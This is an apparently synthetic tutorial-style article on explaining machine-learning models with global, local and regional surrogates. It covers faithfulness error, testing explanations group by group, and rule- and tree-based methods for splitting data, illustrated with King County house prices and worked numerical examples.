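# Explaining a model on typical and atypical cases: testing whether one explanation is enough and splitting the data when it is not

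## Global, local and regional explanations

An explanation of a machine-learning model describes how the model's inputs determine its outputs, in terms simple enough for a person to follow. The field that produces such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It exists because many accurate models contain too many steps for anyone to read directly. Examples include random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks. Most research on how many explanations a model needs concerns tabular data, where each case is a row of named values, or features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

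A global explanation is one simple account, such as one set of weights, for every case the model handles. A local explanation covers one case and those very similar to it. Regional explanations lie between the two, and each covers one region, which is a part of the input space or a group of cases. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts how many people will use a bike-sharing scheme on a given day. "Warm weather increases ridership" is a fair global explanation, but temperature may make no difference on days of pouring rain. A local explanation might attribute 60 extra riders on one particular day to a temperature of 75 degrees, but it wouldn't show how temperature affects ridership on other days. A regional explanation could show that temperature matters more at weekends than on weekdays.

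### The King County houses

The running example is house prices. Center for Spatial Data Science's *KingCounty HouseSales2015* (2020) covers 21,613 home sales in Seattle and the surrounding county between May 2014 and May 2015. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, trained a random forest on these data to predict the price of a house. Prices ranged from $72,000 to $7.7 million, with a median of $452,000. To make the explanations easier to read, they used only four of the 22 available features: the number of bathrooms (partial bathrooms count as fractions), the living area, the age and the grade, which rates construction quality, including materials and workmanship.

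Bo and colleagues trained the forest on 80% of the sales. Its predictions for the remaining 20% differed from the actual price by $139,000 on average. They then split the houses into two regions at a living area of 2,500 square feet, the threshold selected by their tree-fitting algorithm. Smaller houses form the majority region and larger ones the minority region.

They decided against using the New York City housing data from an earlier study because a single linear model already predicted those prices very accurately, which shows that some models need only one explanation.

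### Surrogates and faithfulness error

A surrogate is a simple model that someone fits to the outputs of a complex model in order to explain it. The surrogates for the King County forest are linear:

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the feature values of a house, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, called factors, and w₀ is a constant shown on screen as an "adjustment". A reader multiplies each feature value by its factor and adds the products and the constant to estimate what the forest will predict. Bo and colleagues fitted the factors by minimising the squared difference between this estimate and the forest's prediction, without using the actual sale prices.

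Each house therefore has three prices: the sale price y, the forest's prediction f(x) and the surrogate's estimate g(x). Faithfulness error is the gap between g(x) and f(x), while the model's own error is the gap between f(x) and y. For a 66-year-old house with 1¾ bathrooms, 1,500 square feet and a grade of 6, the forest predicts $336,000 and the regional explanation for smaller houses gives $314,000. The faithfulness error is $22,000, regardless of the sale price.

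An explanation can be faithful to a model and still describe something false about the world. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) therefore distinguishes faithfulness from correctness, using a well-known medical example. In one set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than others because doctors knew they were at higher risk and treated them sooner. A model that learns from such records will predict a lower risk for asthmatics. A faithful explanation has to show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, even though this is medically wrong, because a doctor would need to know that the model makes this error.

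The two errors can also move independently across the same data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The measure of fit was the share of variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between f and g) / (variance of f)

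The surrogate's fit to the network was about 0.65 on held-out cases from the middle of the distribution. Among the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes it fell to 0.289, although the network's own error hardly changed (a root mean squared error of 0.548, against 0.519 in the middle). Among the 10% with the highest incomes the fit stayed at about 0.65, but the network's error rose to 0.927, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. The surrogate can do better because its error in predicting prices is the sum of g − f (its prediction minus the network's) and f − y (the network's prediction minus the actual price), which partly cancel when their signs differ. Results from one small network on one data set don't establish how often this happens, but they do show that the surrogate's fit to the network can't be reliably inferred from the network's own error, or the reverse.

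A faithfulness score also depends on the cases used to calculate it. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) reports that researchers compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's over a whole data set, separately for each class when some classes are much larger than others, or only near one case. An average over a whole data set mostly reflects the common cases.

### How much one explanation covers

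*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formalizes the global and local definitions. A global explanation is a low-complexity model that approximates f well over the part of the input space where people intend to use f. A local explanation meets the same two conditions over a ball, which is the set of all inputs within a distance r of one case. The local definition depends on the distance measure and the radius, and changing either can change the explanation of the same prediction.

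Simplicity is what makes a global explanation readable, and it has a cost. In Camburu's judgement an interpretable model can hardly capture all the irregularities that a highly non-linear one has learned. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the danger as a global surrogate smoothing away distinct regimes. An artificial model from Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, makes it easy to see how:

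f(X) = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ when X₆ is negative
f(X) = a₃X₃ + a₄X₄ when X₆ is positive

Suppose that the features are independent and that X₆ is positive in half of the cases and negative in the other half. A least-squares linear fit to all the cases then gives each of the four features half the weight it has where the model uses it. This is wrong for both signs of X₆, because two of the weights should be twice as large and the other two should be zero. Two regional explanations, one for each sign of X₆, reproduce the model exactly.

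Local methods can also get this example wrong. Amoukou and Brunel examined Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a single prediction among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over every possible subset of the others. When X₆ is negative, X₃ and X₄ do not affect the output, but they generally still receive credit in proportion to the share of cases where X₆ is positive. This happens because the average includes subsets without X₆, which bring in the half of the model that applies only when X₆ is positive.

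Definitions of regional explanations vary more. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) requires a partition, meaning that the regions cover the whole input space without overlapping, so every case has exactly one explanation. Britton's earlier definition is looser and treats regional explanations as exceptions. The global explanation applies unless a case falls into a cluster that the model handles differently, ideally one with a short description of which cases belong to it. A list of exceptions can be shorter than a partition, but it still relies on the global explanation for every other case.

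Covering the input space more finely takes more factors. Bo and colleagues count n factors for a global explanation with n features and up to kn for k regions (fewer if the regions share some factors). Explaining each of N cases locally takes Nn factors. For the King County houses, excluding constants, one global explanation takes 4 factors, explaining the two regions takes at most 8, and explaining every house separately takes 86,452.

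Nobody would read 86,452 factors, and a few local explanations can't replace them because factors from one house may not hold for the next. For example, the local explanation for the 66-year-old house matches the forest's prediction to within 0.1%, but it subtracts $2,200 for each bathroom and $7,100 for each step in construction grade. The regional explanation for smaller houses adds $16,000 and $120,000 respectively. Someone who applied the local factors to another house would expect better construction to lower the price.

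Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, describes a similar problem with examples. Someone who wants to learn what a species of bird looks like may turn to a photograph without knowing that the bird in it is atypical. A field guide avoids this by illustrating a typical bird. To tell whether the features in a photograph belong to typical birds of the species, all of them or a minority, the viewer needs to know how the photograph was chosen. Local explanations have the same problem, which a regional explanation solves by stating which cases it covers.

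Researchers can directly test whether people can apply an explanation to new cases. In forward simulation, a person studies a model's explanations, then looks at the feature values of a case and predicts the model's output. Researchers score the prediction against the model's actual output, not the correct answer for the case.

### Four meanings of "atypical"

Writers on explanation use "atypical", "outlier" and "special case" in at least four senses. A case may be rare in the data, it may lie in a minority region, the model may treat it differently from other cases, or the explanation may fit it badly. These often coincide, but a case can meet one description without meeting the others. Bo and colleagues use the words in the regional sense, as does most of what follows, so typical cases are those in the majority region and atypical cases are those in a minority region.

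A case is rare when few others resemble it. One house in the King County records has 33 bedrooms, while the average is between three and four, so its record is very unusual. But the number of bedrooms is not among the four features, so it affects neither the forest's prediction nor the region in which the house falls. If the house's bathrooms, area, grade and age are ordinary, the forest predicts an ordinary price for it.

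A case in a minority region, by contrast, need not be rare. More than a quarter of the King County sales, over 5,000 houses, were of houses with at least 2,500 square feet, and a buyer in Seattle would not find them unusual. They are the minority only because the other region is larger, and a different threshold would change which houses belong to the minority region.

Different treatment concerns the model itself: the same change in a feature moves the output differently for different cases. Herbinger and colleagues built a toy model in which this happens with no minority anywhere:

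f(X) = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

In one example, X₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Raising X₁ by one unit raises the output by 3 when X₂ is 1, but lowers it by 3 when X₂ is −1. The average effect of X₁ is zero, so a global explanation built on averages would make X₁ look irrelevant even though it matters in every case. The two halves are equally common, so calling one of them typical would be arbitrary. Cases that the model treats alike can also be far apart in the input space, as Amoukou and Brunel point out when they group cases by which features matter to their predictions.

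An explanation fits a case badly when its faithfulness error is large, and this error can be larger for the majority of cases than for the outliers. Bo and colleagues also explained a random forest that predicts the fuel efficiency of 398 cars, splitting the data at 92 horsepower. The global explanation had a larger average faithfulness error in the majority region than in the minority region, which held the nominal outliers. Fit also depends on the explanation as much as on the case. In the model that switches features at X₆ = 0, a single linear explanation misdescribes cases on both sides, but a separate one for each side fits the same cases perfectly.

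## Testing whether one explanation holds for atypical cases

An explanation can have a low average error and still misdescribe a whole group of cases, so the test is to measure its faithfulness error group by group. It has five steps:

1. Fit the explanation to the model's outputs on one part of the data and hold out the rest.
2. Choose candidate groups of held-out cases before looking at any errors. Large houses, cases with extreme predictions and groups that experts already treat differently are natural candidates.
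3. Calculate the mean faithfulness error for each group and for all the held-out cases together.
4. Look for groups whose error is well above the overall average.
5. In each group, check whether the model's output moves in the direction that the sign of each factor indicates.

It is best to choose the groups before measuring their errors, because anyone who searches through enough groups will find one with a large error by chance. A large error in a small group can be hard to see in the overall average. If 10% of the cases have five times the error of the rest, the average is only 1.4 times the majority's error. Bo and colleagues fitted a global explanation to the King County houses, and its average error was about twice as large for larger houses as for smaller ones. Larger houses also cost more, so it helps to compare each group's error with the spread of prices within that group.

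Step 5 catches mistakes that the size of the error can miss. An explanation can give a feature a factor with the wrong sign and still estimate outputs closely if the feature hardly varies within the group, or if the constant makes up the difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, checked directions by making 20 copies of a case that differed in only one feature, spread over a tenth of the feature's range on either side. They counted the output as rising if its average was higher for the ten copies with the larger feature values than for the other ten. The copies need to be fairly far apart when the model is a random forest, because a forest's output changes only at the thresholds where its trees split, so a tiny change in a feature usually has no effect.

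### A ten-case example

Suppose that a model has one input and that for the inputs 1 to 10 its outputs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 13 and 18. The output rises by 1 per step up to input 8 and by 5 per step after that. The least-squares line through all ten cases is:

g(x) = 1.61x − 2.13

To keep the arithmetic short, the same ten cases serve for both fitting and testing.

| Cases | Mean error of the line | R² | Model's rise per step | Line's rise per step |
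|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.5 | 0.86 | 1, then 5 | 1.6 |
| Inputs 1 to 8 | 1.3 | 0.57 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Inputs 9 and 10 | 2.4 | −0.36 | 5 | 1.6 |

The mean error for the last two cases is nearly twice that for the first eight, although the overall R² of 0.86 suggests a good fit. R² is also lower within each group than overall. The groups' average outputs are 4.5 and 15.5, and the difference between them accounts for 78% of the variation in all ten outputs. A rising line captures much of that difference even if it describes neither group well. The negative R² for inputs 9 and 10 means that the line fits them worse than their own average would.

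The factor of 1.6 is too large for the first eight cases and about a third of the right size for the last two. At input 9, the line's error is still only 0.7, the third smallest of the ten, because the line crosses the model's curve nearby. A small error on one case doesn't show that the factor is right. The table also depends on knowing which cases to separate, and someone who didn't suspect the last two would have to search for the split.

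### Averages that hide a minority

Plots of average effects can hide a minority completely. The most common is the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it, an analyst sets the feature to a value v in every case, leaves the other features alone and averages the predictions, then repeats this for other values:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ with the feature set to v)

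Suppose the output rises by 1 for each unit of the feature in 90% of cases and falls by 1 in the other 10%. The slope of the plot is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which slightly understates the effect for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority. In general, for a minority share p, the slope is 1 − 2p. This is positive whenever p is below one half, so the sign of the slope cannot be used to detect the minority.

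A linear surrogate has the same problem. If the feature has the same distribution in both groups and the surrogate has no information about which group a case belongs to, least squares also gives a factor of 0.8. When the output is x for the majority and −x for the minority, the surrogate's error is 0.2|x| for the majority and 1.8|x| for the minority. The group-by-group test would reveal this ninefold difference if the minority were one of the candidate groups.

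An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot can reveal the minority without any candidate groups. It uses the same calculation but draws a separate curve for each case instead of the average. With ten cases, a reader would see nine rising lines and one falling line. Britton points out that these plots become harder to read as cases are added, because the curves overlap. With 10,000 cases, 1,000 falling lines could be hard to see among 9,000 rising ones. Starting every curve at the same height makes the directions easier to compare, and a table of the share of falling curves in each group avoids the overlap.

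Like partial dependence plots, ICE plots change one feature while holding the others fixed, which can produce cases that never occur. In Britton's example, a plot of height in a set of health records would include predictions for children six feet tall. A curve that reverses only at such values may describe the model accurately without affecting any real case, so where a curve reverses matters as much as the reversal itself.

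### A local explanation applied to another house

Local explanations fail in the opposite way. One example is the explanation for the 66-year-old house, which Bo and colleagues produced with LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear model to cases similar to the one being explained. The table below applies the factors from that explanation to a larger, newer house from the same study.

| Feature | Local factor | Smaller house | Larger house |
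|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | −$2,200 | 1.75 → −$3,850 | 2.5 → −$5,500 |
| Living area (thousand sq ft) | −$18,000 | 1.5 → −$27,000 | 2.8 → −$50,400 |
| Grade | −$7,100 | 6 → −$42,600 | 9 → −$63,900 |
| Age (years) | $190 | 66 → $12,540 | 16 → $3,040 |
| Constant | | $396,000 | $396,000 |
| Explanation's estimate | | about $335,000 | about $279,000 |
| Forest's prediction | | $336,000 | $645,000 |

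Bo and colleagues did not make this comparison. It uses the rounded factors they display, and the larger house's grade of 9 is inferred from grade's contribution to the price in their table.

For the larger house, the explanation's estimate is $366,000 too low, an error of more than half the forest's prediction. The explanation also wrongly prices the larger house below the smaller one, because the larger house has more bathrooms, more space and better construction, and all three have negative factors. These factors caused little error for the smaller house because the constant made up most of its estimate.

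LIME's explanation of a house is meant to apply only to similar houses, so this isn't a fault in the method. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that local explanations aren't designed for general understanding, but are so common that people are likely to use them for it anyway.

### What local explanations imply about other inputs

Some failure of this kind is unavoidable when the model is more complex than the explanation. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, all approximate the model with a simple function over some neighbourhood of a case. It then proves a "no free lunch" theorem. Any explanation that fits one neighbourhood well has an error of at least d somewhere in another neighbourhood, where d is the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of the chosen form can achieve over all inputs.

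In the ten-case example, no straight line comes within 3.1 of every output, so d is about 3.1. The line g(x) = x fits the first eight cases exactly and misses the tenth by 8. The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists but doesn't show where it is, and that neighbourhood may contain no realistic cases.

Even the neighbourhood closest to the case can be a bad one. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* tested this on the half-moons data, a standard artificial dataset in which two classes form interlocking crescents.

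This 2018 paper found that LIME's surrogate matched the model less accurately near the case being explained than over a wider area, because distant data had influenced the fit. Anyone who plans to rely on a local explanation should therefore measure its error at several distances.

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, studied how well explanations carry over to nearby cases. Their measure takes a real case, picks a random point near it, and uses that point's explanation to estimate the model's output for the real case. The average squared difference is called mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, or MNF, although a lower value is better. They prove a bound for methods that fit all their local explanations to one shared sample of m cases:

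MNF on new cases ≤ MNF on the sample + a penalty proportional to ρR

Here R measures the complexity of the simple functions used as explanations, and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, from 1 when they coincide to √m when they are separate. If the neighbourhoods are narrow, each explanation depends on few cases and the penalty may not shrink as the sample grows. Wide neighbourhoods keep the penalty small, but a simple function may not fit so many cases. When Li and colleagues widened the neighbourhoods in experiments with neural networks on several regression data sets, the gap between the sample and new cases mostly narrowed.

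The bound covers only the average over cases, so it gives no guarantee for any particular case. Li and colleagues defend the average as a useful summary, like a model's overall accuracy. But it can hide poor results on an atypical group, just as the average error of a global explanation can, so local explanations also need to be tested group by group.

A different problem affects attributions such as Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues examined methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions for a case add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction over a baseline, such as the training data. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature receives the attribution it would have on its own. Both properties hold for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and for Integrated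 Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

An example from the family of models they analyse shows why such attributions can mislead. Let f(x) = x² − x. At x = 1, the output is 0 and the slope is +1, so a small increase in x raises the output. If x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6 over the baseline, the average output is 0.6, and completeness requires an attribution of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. A reader could wrongly take the negative sign to mean that increasing x lowers the output.

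Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any attribution can occur with any behaviour near the case, as long as the class of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions. Changing the model far from the case changes the baseline average, and therefore the attribution, without affecting the output nearby. Suppose a user relies on the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. In the worst case over possible models, the user's chances of being right about a rising model and about a falling one add up to no more than 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

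Two further results suggest that the problem is common and not limited to worst cases. In a family of simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under a mild condition on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They used attributions to judge whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output responded to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

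Using a simpler model doesn't always solve the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features rather than individual features.

Querying the model directly avoids these limits. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries can detect whether the output responds to a feature, without false alarms, with a probability of:

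1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

L is the fastest rate at which the output can change, δ is how far the feature moves and ε is the smallest change that matters. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 44 queries give a 99% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and one of the paper's examples with ten features needs about 20,000 for a detection chance above 90%. The direction check in step 5 needs far fewer queries because it changes one feature at a time, but it can miss effects that appear only when several features change together.

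### Stating where an explanation applies

An explanation can convey more about a model if it comes with a statement of which cases it covers. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. They measure complexity by how well the models in the set can fit random labels, so an explanation that rules out some models is still uninformative if the remaining ones can fit random labels as well as before.

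By this definition, the gradient at one case is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, because another such function could have the same gradient at that point and behave differently a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if there are known limits on its size and on how quickly it changes. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but can be informative when the depth is limited.

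Stating where an explanation applies can replace some of this knowledge about the model. Günther and colleagues prove that, for functions whose gradients have a known maximum size, a gradient explanation becomes informative when it comes with a radius and a limit on how quickly the explanation changes within that radius. They find a similar effect for anchors, which are rules such as "living area under 2,500 square feet" that define a region where the model usually gives the same classification. An anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, provided it has no exceptions. Their standard for "informative" is strict, and they don't yet measure how much information an explanation provides, so a rule with a few exceptions may still be useful in practice.

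One objection is that a local explanation only has to account for a single decision, not the model's behaviour at other inputs. Günther and colleagues reply that the explanation methods themselves use the model's behaviour at other inputs, so that behaviour affects the explanation. They also doubt that anyone could formally judge an explanation method by looking at each explanation in isolation.

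*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding how widely an existing explanation applies. Starting from one case, the method searches for the largest box centred on it within which the explanation's fidelity, or agreement with the model, stays above a chosen threshold. The algorithm queries the model at points inside a trial box. If it finds no point where fidelity is below the threshold, it tries a larger box. If it finds one, it tries a width between the failed box and the last successful one. The most elaborate version concentrates its queries around the points where fidelity is lowest.

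The test gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so it could miss an atypical group that occupies a tiny part of the box. If the explanation fails in a share p of the box, the probability that Q uniformly random queries all miss the failure is at most e^(−Qp). With 1,000 queries, this bound is less than 1 in 20,000 when p is 1%, but about 37% when p is 0.1%.

The box may also contain unrealistic cases. Li and colleagues warn that neighbourhoods which ignore the relationships between features can give too much weight to inputs that would never occur, where a model often behaves erratically. A trust region has the same problem, since the box would stop growing if the explanation failed on an impossible combination of bathrooms and living area. Checking the explanation on real held-out cases within the box would show whether the failures matter.

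People also have to understand the stated scope of an explanation. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, give the example of a model that helps doctors predict diabetes. A local explanation might carry a disclaimer that it applies only to this patient and doesn't mean that glucose is the most important factor in every case. They argue that such warnings may not be enough, because an explanation leaves too many things unspecified to list them all, and users may not know how to act on the warning. Even a regional explanation doesn't show how important a feature is outside its region.

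Xuan and colleagues propose pairing explanations so that each gives information that people are likely to infer wrongly from the other, but they have not yet tested this with users. A disclaimer alone only limits the cases an explanation is used for. It could warn the owner of the larger house in King County not to rely on the smaller house's factors, but the owner would still need an explanation that covers larger houses.

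## Splitting the data with rules on the input features

Giving larger houses their own explanation requires a rule with a size cutoff. Several methods find such rules automatically by searching over the input features. They search in similar ways but minimise different quantities, so they can split the same data differently.

### Linear model trees

A linear model tree is a decision tree that ends each branch in a linear equation instead of a single number. Bo and colleagues used one to divide the King County houses. Its inputs are the feature values of the training cases and the model's outputs for them. Its result is a threshold on one feature and a set of factors for each side of the threshold. The search for one split has four steps:

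1. Choose a feature and a threshold, and divide the cases into those below the threshold and the rest.
2. Fit a linear equation to the model's outputs on each side.
3. Add up the squared errors of the two fits.
4. Repeat for every feature and threshold, and keep the split with the lowest total error.

To create more than two regions, the algorithm repeats the search inside each region. Bo and colleagues stopped after one split to keep the explanations simple. The search split the houses at 2,500 square feet and, for a model that estimates heart disease risk, split the patients at age 58.

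The ten-case example has only one feature, so there are nine possible splits. Its outputs are 1 to 8 for the first eight cases, and 13 and 18 for the last two.

| Split | Total squared error | Factor on the left | Factor on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| After case 1 | 31.7 | – | 1.7 |
| After case 2 | 27.6 | 1 | 1.9 |
| After case 3 | 22.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| After case 4 | 17.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
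| After case 5 | 11.2 | 1 | 3 |
| After case 6 | 4.8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| After case 7 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| After case 8 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| After case 9 | 10.0 | 1.3 | – |

A dash marks a side with a single case, which is too few to determine a factor. The splits after cases 7 and 8 tie on error because case 8 lies on both the left line, y = x, and the right line, y = 5x − 32, which both give 8 when x is 8. Requiring at least three cases in every region would break the tie in favour of the split after case 7.

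The linear equations matter as much as the threshold. An ordinary regression tree, which gives each region one constant value, would also split after case 8, but its squared error would be 54.5, which is higher than the error of a single line with no split.

The procedure doesn't force the two lines to meet at the threshold. They do meet in the best split here, but after a split at case 5, the left line gives 5.5 for an input of 5.5 and the right line gives 2.9. The explanation then shows a drop that the model doesn't have. The same can happen at 2,500 square feet, where all the factors and the constant change at once. Also, because the errors are squared, a few cases with very large errors, such as the most expensive houses, can determine where the split goes.

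A more basic weakness is that the search looks only one split ahead. Suppose a model's output is x when two yes-or-no features A and B have the same value and −x when they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. After a split on A, the output on each side is still x in half the cases and −x in the other half, so the best factor for x is 0 on both sides, as it was before. A search that stops when a split brings no improvement would stop here, although splitting on A and then on B would explain the model exactly. Other methods that choose one split at a time have the same weakness.

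### Rules that name a region and rules that describe it

Factors suit models with numerical outputs. Many models instead assign each case to a class, such as "depressed" or "healthy", and a set of if-then rules can explain them. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) introduced BETA, which writes these rules on two levels. An outer rule defines a region, and inner rules describe the model's logic there. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presented BETA's successor, MUSE, which keeps the same format and objective.

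Part of a rule set about bail decisions, from Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, illustrates the format:

If the current offence is a misdemeanour and the defendant has at most one prior arrest:
- if the defendant earns at least 70,000, then not risky
- if the defendant has no children, owns no house and has previously been in jail, then risky

MUSE needs a data set, the class that the model assigns to each case, and a list of candidate conditions. A standard algorithm called Apriori generates the candidates by finding combinations of feature values that occur together in at least 1% of cases. MUSE then looks for the set of rules with the highest score:

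score = a × coverage − b × disagreement − c × rule overlap − d × conditions − e × feature overlap

The weights a to e set the importance of each term.

| Term | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Cases that satisfy at least one rule |
| Disagreement | For each rule, cases that satisfy it but that the model puts in a different class |
| Rule overlap | For each pair of rules, cases that satisfy both |
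| Conditions | All conditions in the rules, counting an outer rule's conditions again for each of its inner rules |
| Feature overlap | Features that appear in both an outer and an inner rule |

The last term keeps the features that define regions separate from those that describe the model's behaviour inside them. Lakkaraju and colleagues also set fixed limits on size, which in their experiments were 20 rules, five regions and seven conditions in any outer or inner rule.

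These regions can overlap or leave gaps, unlike the regions of a tree. If a case satisfies several rules, MUSE applies the one that agrees with the model most often. If a case satisfies none, MUSE assigns it the most common class among the uncovered cases.

There are too many possible rule sets to try them all, so MUSE uses an approximate local search:

1. Start with the single rule that has the highest score.
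2. Delete a rule if that raises the score by more than a tiny set proportion.
3. Add a new rule, removing up to three others if necessary, if that raises the score by the same margin and respects the limits.
4. When no such change remains, set the chosen rules aside and search again among the other candidates. After four rounds, keep the set with the highest score.

Lakkaraju and colleagues cite a guarantee that this kind of search achieves at least about a fifth of the best possible score. This means little for the quality of an explanation, because they add large constants to the score to keep it positive, and an empty rule set receives all of them. With equal weights, an empty rule set would score far more than a fifth of the maximum.

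The experiments are better evidence that the search works. In their 2017 paper on BETA, Lakkaraju and colleagues explained a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression from the records of about 33,000 people. With five regions, BETA's rules matched the network's predictions in about 85% of cases, while LIME needed about 20 local explanations to do the same. Between 95% and 98% of cases satisfied at least one rule, and the overlap between rules was 1% to 2%.

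For MUSE, Lakkaraju and colleagues set the weights using 5% of the data. They started each weight at 100 and lowered them one at a time, as long as the rules covered at least 95% of these cases, no more than 5% satisfied several rules, and the rules agreed with the model on at least 85%. All three targets are averages over cases, so the rules still need testing group by group.

Users can also choose which features define the regions, and MUSE then builds the outer rules only from conditions on those features. A doctor who asks about exercise and smoking might get one region for patients who exercise and don't smoke and another for those who smoke and don't exercise. In a small user study, these tailored explanations roughly halved the time people took to answer questions about the model.

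MUSE still chooses which combinations of the selected features get their own region. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared this with giving every combination a region and running an existing rule-learning method separately in each. Over 100 random choices of features, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than one such method and 38% fewer than another at the same level of agreement with the model.

Rules can closely match a model's predictions without using the same features as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail classifier that relied on race and gender, then used a modified version of MUSE to explain it without mentioning either. The explanations matched the classifier on 97% to 98% of held-out cases because other features carried much of the same information. Of the law students who saw the classifier, 9% said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw one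 of these explanations.

When features are correlated, the regions a search finds can be misleading in the same way. If large houses nearly always have many bathrooms, a rule about bathrooms can pick out almost the same houses as a rule about living area, even if the model uses only area. Letting users choose the features partly helps, because someone who suspects that race matters can ask for regions based on race. Only one of six law students who could explore the bail classifier this way trusted it, but six people are too few to measure the benefit.

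### Splitting where effect curves disagree

The methods so far choose regions where a simple explanation reproduces the model's outputs. Regional effect methods instead look for regions where a feature has the same effect on every case. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) starts from the individual conditional expectation curves described earlier, which show how the model's output for each case changes with one feature. It requires a data set, access to the model's predictions and a feature of interest, and it produces a tree of regions with an average curve for each.

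REPID first shifts every curve so that its mean is zero. Without this step, two houses with very different prices would appear to disagree even if an extra bathroom added the same amount to both. It then measures the disagreement within a region:

disagreement = Σ over cases, Σ over feature values, (the case's shifted curve − the region's average curve)²

The algorithm tries every threshold on every other feature, calculates the disagreement on each side, and keeps the split with the lowest total. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this disagreement depends only on interactions, meaning how other features change the effect of the feature of interest. A curved effect that is the same for every case does not increase the disagreement.

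In the earlier example with a slope of 1 for 90% of cases and −1 for the rest, the average slope is 0.8, and the disagreement is proportional to the variance of the slopes:

0.9 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.8)² = 0.36

A split that separates the two groups reduces the variance to 0, because all slopes within a region are then the same. This is possible only if the data contain a feature that can separate the groups. If the best available rule puts the whole minority in one region with an equal number of majority cases, that region has a variance of 1 and contains 20% of the cases. The average variance over both regions, weighted by size, is then 0.2, so the split removes less than half of the disagreement.

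Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on a random forest trained on 500 artificial cases, where the slope of the output with respect to x₂ depends on two other features:

| | x₁ ≤ 0 | x₁ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ = 0 | 8 | 16 |
| x₃ = 1 | −8 | 0 |

In the formula that generated the data, x₃ accounts for 80% of the variance in these slopes and x₁ for 20%. REPID split the forest's curves on x₃ first, which removed 83.5% of the disagreement. It then split both halves on x₁, which removed another 14%, for a total of 97.5% before rounding.

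Herbinger and colleagues also tested REPID on less tidy, real data, examining how age affected the survival predictions of a random forest trained on 891 Titanic passengers. REPID split the passengers by sex, class, fare and port of embarkation, which removed 64% of the disagreement. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival fell steeply from birth until somewhere between 20 and 30. For women in the higher classes or with expensive tickets, it was high at every age. The average curve for all passengers falls until about 20 and then flattens, so it describes neither group well.

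The analyst can have REPID stop at a maximum depth, when a region would become too small, or when a split brings too little improvement compared with the split above it. For the Titanic data, the limits were three levels of splits, at least 30 passengers per region, and an improvement at least 20% as large as that from the split above.

REPID finds regions for one feature at a time, so age and fare could have different regions. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with GADGET, which finds one set of regions for all the features being explained. The user names the features to explain and the features that may define regions. GADGET then adds up the disagreement for all the features being explained and chooses the split that reduces the sum most.

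In one test, a neural network learned a function in which the output rises by 3 per unit of X₁ when X₃ is positive and falls by 3 otherwise. The network's average curve for X₁ was nearly flat. GADGET split the data at X₃ = −0.003, almost exactly the true threshold of 0, and removed 99% of the disagreement across all three features.

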